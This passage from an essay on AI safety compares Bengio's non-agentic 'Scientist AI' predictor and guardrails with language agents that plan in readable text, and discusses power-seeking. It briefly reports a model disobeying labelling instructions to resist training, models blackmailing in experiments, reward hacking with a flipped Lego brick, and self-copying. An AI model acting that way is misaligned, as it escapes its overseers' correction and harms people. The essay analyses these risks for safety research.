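(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.72

The statement raises the probability only from 70% to 72%, because the company would probably have made it even if the product were unsafe. If an independent laboratory passes 99% of safe products and only 10% of unsafe ones, its pass would raise the probability to about 96%. The system would also treat expressions of desire as evidence. If it read a story in which a robot begged to stay switched on, it would try to explain why someone wrote that, but it would not learn to beg.

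Training would also differ under *consequence invariance*, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires. Developers would train the system to explain a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. An economist paid to explain the recessions of the last century gains nothing by causing a new one, but an economist who gets a bonus when next year's forecast comes true might gain by causing the recession they predicted.

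Forecasts can still affect what they predict. If a system publishes a 90% probability that a bank will fail this week, depositors may panic and the bank may fail, but if it publishes 5%, the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate, so a system free to choose between them would have power over the bank. The 2025 proposal was to ask the system what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. In the 2026 version, the system predicts the effects of publishing each forecast, and a separate program chooses which one to publish by rules that people can inspect.

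The system can also serve as a *guardrail*. Before another AI acts, the guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

### The safety argument and its limits

Training might accidentally produce a predictor that helped bring about a disaster by hiding the danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. The predictor would usually have to underestimate harm on many different questions, in ways that fitted together, and they think very few possible predictors would do that. They prove, under stated assumptions, that:

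chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups that do about equally well on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share of any group. As an invented example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

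The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. If a harmful plan needed 40 false reassurances, each independent and with a 50% chance of occurring, all 40 would occur by accident only about once in a trillion tries. But the errors could have a common cause, such as a hidden goal that leads the predictor to give all 40. The researchers reply that training would not push the predictor towards such a goal, and that so many coordinated errors would tend to make it worse at explaining the data. This is plausible, but somebody would have to build and test the system to find out how small the numbers are.

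They also set aside honest mistakes caused by too little data. For example, if nobody had yet discovered that a solvent was poisonous, the predictor might tell everyone who asked that it was safe. They list what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but don't yet provide a finished algorithm.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

People can use a system without goals to work out how to achieve their own. A fraudster could ask which of ten emails would be most likely to persuade a pensioner to send money, send that one, report her reply and ask what to write next. Automating these steps would make the predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and say a user might even create such an agent by accident. They would use guardrails to refuse dangerous questions, but they accept that preventing misuse also requires security and laws. The 2026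 safety argument covers only the predictor, so it doesn't show that agents built from the predictor would be safe.

Competition may be harder to deal with. A company that wants its software fixed would rather have an AI that fixes it than one that estimates whether a fix would work. The researchers recognise that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI. Part of their answer is that Scientist AI could supervise other people's agents. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A careful company would therefore need a second very capable system that a careless rival could do without.

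They also argue that much of the value of AI doesn't require agents. In science, for example, the system could suggest experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could run them. If countries could get many of the benefits this way, they might more easily agree to limit agents. This seems right for some research, though a rival whose AI ran its own automated laboratory would probably work faster.

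LawZero, which started in 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, is still building the system. In September 2026, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for more researchers and computing power (LawZero, 2026). This funding will let it test the idea at a larger scale, but it is too early to know whether a predictor like this could match the best agents.

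### Copying and enlarging a human-like mind

People also have reason to fear human-like AI regardless of its goals. Human thinking already works, so a machine that thought as we do might become far more powerful without anyone discovering a new way of thinking. Its owners could copy it, speed it up and give it more memory.

Copying a good accountant a thousand times would get more accounts done. According to the scaling argument, a larger human-like mind would also have better ideas. Ideas are often useful in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly: ten ideas can form 45 pairs, while a thousand can form 499,500. When the ideas are spread across different people, nobody considers most of these pairs. A single larger mind could think of any pair whenever it was relevant.

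Good habits of thought could spread quickly too. A gifted mathematician may need years to teach a few students her way of approaching problems, but ten thousand copies of an AI could share it at once. Some skills are also hard for people to practise because life is short. A scientist can choose research that takes forty years to produce results only once or twice, but an AI that didn't age could make many such choices and learn from how they turned out.

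Bengio and colleagues add that AIs can exchange information much faster than people can speak or write. They also suggest that an AI might make more copies of itself to improve the chances of achieving its goals.

An AI that thinks as we do might become powerful very quickly, but one that thinks differently would be harder to predict by imagining ourselves in its place.

The scaling argument is a weaker case against human-like AI in particular than it seems, because developers can copy any program, including a chess program that thinks nothing like humans. Human likeness mainly gives us a reason to expect that more of the same kind of thinking would keep helping, since humanity has achieved a great deal by adding more people and communicating better.

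Faster thinking also helps less when a project depends on more than thinking. In a hypothetical drug project, researchers spend 60% of their time thinking and 40% waiting for cells to grow. If an AI did the thinking 100 times faster, the project would take 0.6/100 + 0.4, or about 41%, of the original time, making it about two and a half times as fast. The gains could be much larger in mathematics or programming, where there is less waiting. Most pairs of ideas are also useless, and finding the good ones takes time.

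Rapid growth in ability isn't harmful in itself, but it leaves people less time to notice and correct a system's mistakes. An AI could also have both problems in the dilemma, if it is similar enough to us to improve quickly but different in the ways that matter for predicting what it will do.

### Agents that plan in ordinary language

Some philosophers think AI is safer when it resembles humans in a certain way. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend agents that plan in ordinary language, using beliefs and desires written in text people can read.

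Such a *language agent* is a program built around a language model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. One resident, Sam Moore, wanted to run in a local election. He worked like this:

1. The program recorded what Sam observed as ordinary sentences.
2. The language model rated how important these memories were and drew general conclusions from them.
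3. The program gave the model Sam's goals and most relevant memories, and the model wrote a plan for the day.
4. Sam followed the plan, and the model revised it when something unexpected happened.

By the end of the day, everyone in town was discussing his chances.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design makes it easier to give an AI the right goal. Researchers once tried to train an AI to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The AI learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. With a language agent, the researchers could ask for the red brick on top of the blue one, and the language model wouldn't count flipping the red brick over as success.

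Language agents should also be better at distinguishing means from ends. Another AI learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them as if they were valuable in themselves. A language agent told to open chests would know that spare keys were useless. If it had some other goal, people could find out by reading its files.

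The philosophers apply this to Carlsmith's estimates. Multiplying his probabilities for four premises gives a risk of 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%, if AGI arrives. If language agents make the first and third probabilities ten times smaller and halve the second, the risk falls to about 0.05%. If they only halve the first and third and reduce the second by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%. These reductions illustrate the philosophers' own judgments, and the two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the arithmetic adds no support to those judgments.

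### How current agents compare

Many current agents write plans and keep notes in ordinary language. But developers also use reinforcement learning to train the language models inside them, and that can give a model goals that nobody wrote down. The problem with the Lego brick may then return inside the language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned that if language agents performed worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning, developers would have a reason to invest more in reinforcement learning.

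In the transcript-labelling experiment, Claude Mythos Preview usually disobeyed a clear instruction when an honest label would have contributed to training it seemed to oppose. This suggests that telling an agent what to do isn't always enough to make it comply.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the language model might secretly have its own goals. They thought it would struggle to pursue them, because nobody would tell it that its answers were controlling an agent. That protection is much weaker now that models often recognise what situation they are in, and even suspect that they are being tested. The philosophers also pointed out that the model could pursue a long plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This is more reassuring, but what a model writes can mislead. In the blackmail experiments, the models' remarks about survival barely influenced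 what they did.

Even so, readable plans are useful. A supervisor who finds "email Kyle about the affair" in an agent's notes has a chance to stop the agent from sending the email. Elizabeth I's spies likewise read the letters of the conspirators who planned to kill her in the Babington plot of 1586. But somebody has to read the plan in time to act on it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent that mines the seabed from a submarine, out of contact with people, and discovers intelligent creatures that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might carry on, as a human might, but expect it would still explain its reasons in plain language. If nobody could read that explanation until the submarine surfaced, people would see it too late to prevent the earlier harm.

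One critic, Yum, argues that making AI easier to align could do more harm than good overall because criminals could also use it more easily. In his reply, Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but points out that the original argument was only about people losing control of AI.

I think Bengio and the two philosophers mostly mean different things by human-like AI. Bengio worries about AI that wants things as people do, whereas the philosophers favor AI that plans in a form people can follow. A single agent could do both, and people could then follow its plans for pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have.

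### The wish to dominate

In a 2019 essay, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that the wish to dominate comes from our evolutionary history, not from intelligence. They saw no reason to expect AI to want to take over unless someone gave it that desire.

This is a good reply to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine will naturally want power, but a machine could also seek power as a means to something else. A hospital manager who hates office politics might still seek control of the budget to shorten waiting times. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point about survival, which an AI could seek as a means to another goal. An AI that didn't love power would have one less reason to seek it, and would be more likely to stop when the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

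An AI could acquire a human-like drive to preserve itself without evolving as we did. Language models learn from text written by people who have this drive. Bengio and colleagues suggest that well-meaning developers might give it to an AI to make the AI seem more human. The researchers also think competition will favour more autonomous systems, which could have an effect a little like natural selection.

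Evolution also gave most of us pity and shame. If we can't assume AI has inherited our wish to dominate, we can't assume it has inherited these restraints either.

### Two mistakes about likeness

People who imagine that every clever machine wants to rule are attributing a human trait to machines without enough evidence. The opposite mistake is to deny that a machine can do something because the ability seems distinctively human. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the same mistake about animals "anthropodenial."

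When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a move that live commentators took for a mistake but that turned out to be crucial to its victory. Their idea of a good move came from human play, which led them to underestimate the machine.

An AI's false message can do harm even if the AI has no real intentions and so, in some philosophical sense, may not be able to deceive anyone. A bank that transfers money because of the message loses the money either way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this problem by saying that their argument requires only that language agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do.

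Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject a related argument that AI safety research is pointless because we don't fully understand consciousness or morality. They are openly hostile to the sceptics they survey, but they are right that the conclusion doesn't follow. We don't need to know whether an AI is conscious to test, for example, whether it gives different answers when it thinks nobody is watching.

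The same person can feel sorry for a chatbot that seems lonely and also assume it could never plan a fraud. The best way to avoid both mistakes is to test for each ability and motive separately.

### Which likenesses protect people

Shared concepts help an AI understand what we mean when we tell it not to hurt anyone. But an AI needs those same concepts to lie convincingly, so sharing them protects us only if the AI has reasonably good motives. Scruples protect us more directly, because an AI with scruples about lying won't lie even when it would benefit. If its scruples fail, people who can follow its reasoning still have a chance to notice and step in.

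Ambition makes an AI more dangerous by giving it a reason to seek power, and a willingness to deceive makes it harder to stop. Open-ended agency, the ability to keep pursuing a goal that has no natural end, gives it time and opportunities to seek power and deceive people.

Developers may find these traits hard to separate, because models learn all of them from the same human writing. But many people have the good traits without the bad ones. A conscientious librarian can understand harm, dislike lying and explain what she is doing without wanting power. Emergent misalignment suggests that bad traits can arise together. Perhaps good ones can too, and the fall in blackmail after Anthropic trained models on principles and stories is some evidence of this.

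A human-like AI character may be harder to keep modest while training it for the long, unsupervised work that companies want. Companies could make this safer by giving it jobs with a clear end, such as cutting a factory's electricity bill by a tenth before March on a fixed budget.
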